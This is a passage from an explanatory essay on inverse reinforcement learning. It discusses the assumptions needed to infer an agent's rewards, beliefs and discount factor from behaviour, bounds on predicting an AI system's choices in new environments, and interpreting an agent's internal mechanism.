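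Across the 16 animations, the average human judgement correlated with the predictions of the team's model at 0.87, the best match of any model they compared. For animations that contained only unintended actions, the team's model did slightly worse than models that allowed only that kind of mistake.

In another experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five English words. The analysis included 27 of the 32 participants. In one animation, the agent spelled "paer" before correcting it to "pear". Participants identified "pear" once all four letters were in the tower, and the correction did not make them less confident.

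These correlations measure agreement with people, and Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's parameters to maximise that agreement. A check with other parameter values suggests that this does not explain their model's advantage. A more important limit is that participants chose from a list of sensible goals, so they could not answer that the agent wanted to waste a key or to write "paer" for a while. The experiments show that people are good at identifying a goal once they know it is a gem or an English word, and the list supplied that normative assumption.

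### Restrictions on beliefs, patience and payoffs

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice write their extra assumptions into the model as restrictions, and we can count how many they need. In the example of the desk and the front door, a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of moving from each place. These probabilities depend on four rewards (for staying and moving in each place), four beliefs about where those actions lead, and a discount factor. With the scale of the rewards fixed, there are nine unknowns and two observations.

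*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual restrictions. Under *rational expectations*, people's beliefs match the real probabilities, so the observer can measure all four beliefs. Fixing the discount factor in advance removes another unknown, and knowing the reward of one "anchor" action in each place removes two more. The observer can then calculate the two remaining rewards exactly from the two choice probabilities.

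Each of these restrictions can be false while the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and a woman takes an umbrella on 70% of mornings. Suppose also that carrying it lowers her utility by 1 and that β is 1. By the Boltzmann formula, her estimate of the chance of rain times the value she places on staying dry must be 1 + ln(0.7/0.3), or about 1.85. Under rational expectations, her estimate is the true 20%, so staying dry is worth 9.2 to her. If she actually believes that it rains on half of all days, staying dry is worth only 3.7, and assuming rational expectations would lead us to mistake her pessimism about the weather for a stronger dislike of getting wet.

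When an observer knows the payoffs, the same reasoning can recover the beliefs. The survey describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The study uses the direction of the serves at each score to infer how the players think direction affects their chances. It also has to restrict the form of these beliefs, because too much is unknown even when the payoffs are given.

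Observers can sometimes also infer an agent's patience, expressed as its discount factor. The survey cites one proof that they can identify it under rational expectations if the rewards meet certain restrictions, and another that they can identify both rewards and discount factors by watching experts with different planning horizons.

In a study of people who read serialised fiction, the anchor action is giving up the story, with its reward set to zero. But what readers give it up for may be better on some days than on others. If there is something good on television on Fridays, the model will wrongly infer that readers like Friday's episodes less.

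Some predictions hold even when the anchor is wrong. The canteen customer chooses lentil soup on 70% of days. If β is 1, the reward of lentil must be 0.85 higher than that of the other soup, but we don't know the level of either reward. A fee that lowers the reward of lentil by 0.5 reduces the difference to 0.35 whatever the levels are, so the model predicts lentil on 59% of days. But if a new recipe makes lentil soup 10% more rewarding, the prediction depends on the levels, which we can't infer from the old choices. The model predicts lentil on 72% of days if the two soups were worth 0.85 and 0, and on 87% if they were worth 10.85 and 10.

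The same distinction holds when choices have later consequences. If two reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping, subtracting the same known fee from both leaves that difference unchanged, so they predict the same response to the fee. They can lead to different choices when the transition probabilities change, as with the advice to the man with the locked kitchen door.

### Predictions without knowing an agent's beliefs

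*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how much an observer can predict about an AI system in a new environment without knowing its beliefs. The paper assumes that the system maximises expected utility, that the observer can see this utility, and that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it.

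Their example is a program that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure, and in this group B works for everyone and A for half. The program now has to treat people who also take a drug that brings everyone to that level. The old results still hold for the 40% who would have had this level anyway, so B helps at least 40% of all patients and A at least 20%. The old results do not show how well either treatment would work for the other 60% at their new blood pressure, so the program may believe anything about them. It may expect B to succeed for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and A for 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

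In general, if the observer has no other information about a patient, it can rule out A exactly when

P(B works and the patient has the level) > P(A works and the patient has the level) + 1 − P(the patient has the level)

The last two terms give the share of patients for whom the old results give no information. If 90% of patients had already had this level, with the same success rates, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.55, and the observer could be sure that the program would not choose A. Watching the program in several environments can narrow the ranges further. If the program learns only that something has changed, and nobody knows how it changed, the observer can't rule out any decision.

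Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour. For example, a system may believe it is fair in the sense that its decision would have turned out equally well for the same patient if that patient had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is consistent with the system either holding or not holding this belief.

The bounds also depend heavily on observing the utility. Bellot and colleagues consider a program that pursues its own idea of health, which the observer can't measure. If nothing connects this idea to the measured outcome, the observer can rule out nothing. If the program also counts at least 90% of the measured successes as successes, the guarantees are weaker but still informative. In the example, the lowest possible advantage of B over A falls from −0.4 to −0.64, on a scale where −1 means no information. The utility is usually unknown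 at the start of inverse reinforcement learning, so these bounds help only after some other assumption has identified it.

### Looking inside the agent

An observer who could inspect the agent's mechanism might need no such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility in an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They return to Alice's poker game with Bob and write two short programs that she might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The second estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. In the hand that the paper describes, both programs call. Anyone who reads the code can see that Alice wants money if she is running the first program, and wants Bob to win if she is running the second.

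The code is easy to read because its variables have helpful names. Suppose Bob's confident betting makes Alice's brain produce the number 0.2, and she calls because 0.2 is below half. If the number is her estimate of her own chance of winning, she expects to lose and wants to flatter Bob. If it is her estimate of Bob's chance, she thinks he is bluffing, expects to win, and wants the money. Nothing in her brain labels the number as one or the other. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of *symbol grounding*, or how symbols inside a system come to mean anything.

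The names are less arbitrary than they may sound, because an observer could watch Alice play a thousand hands and compare the number with the results. If she wins about 20% of the hands in which it is close to 0.2, we have good reason to interpret it as her estimate of her chance of winning. This assumes that her estimates are roughly accurate, which is charity about beliefs. It is a weaker assumption than charity about wants, because the cards provide a standard that does not depend on anybody's taste. Arghal and colleagues similarly labelled the internal activity of their language model by training a probe against the real grid.

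Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if Alice were human, we could usually tell what she wanted by watching her in other situations, such as a hand where she knew Bob's cards. They reply that we already make many normative assumptions whenever we interpret people. This is true, but it does not show that all these assumptions are equally doubtful. For example, an observer can often check the assumption that her estimates are roughly accurate by comparing them with the facts.

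No comparable standard exists for wants. Suppose an observer finds a circuit in someone's brain that predicts how much pain each available action would cause, and another that selects the action with the least. These circuits fit a dislike of pain and its reversed pair equally well. They do count against the indifferent pair, because the choices depend on predicted pain. The own-behaviour pair is also less plausible, because the brain contains no separate target of making exactly these movements. The observer only has to decide whether the person wants less pain or more, and can do so by assuming that a system wants whatever its search selects for.

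This assumption works well for the woman with the tremor. If her shaking comes from an unstable feedback loop that doesn't predict outcomes or compare options, the observer has no search to interpret and no reason to infer that she wants to shake. The smoker is a harder case because one process in his brain may find him cigarettes while another makes plans to quit, and both may predict outcomes and select among them. By inspecting his brain, the observer could learn exactly how the two interact and why the first usually determines what he does, but would still have to decide whether the smoking or the plan to quit is the mistake.
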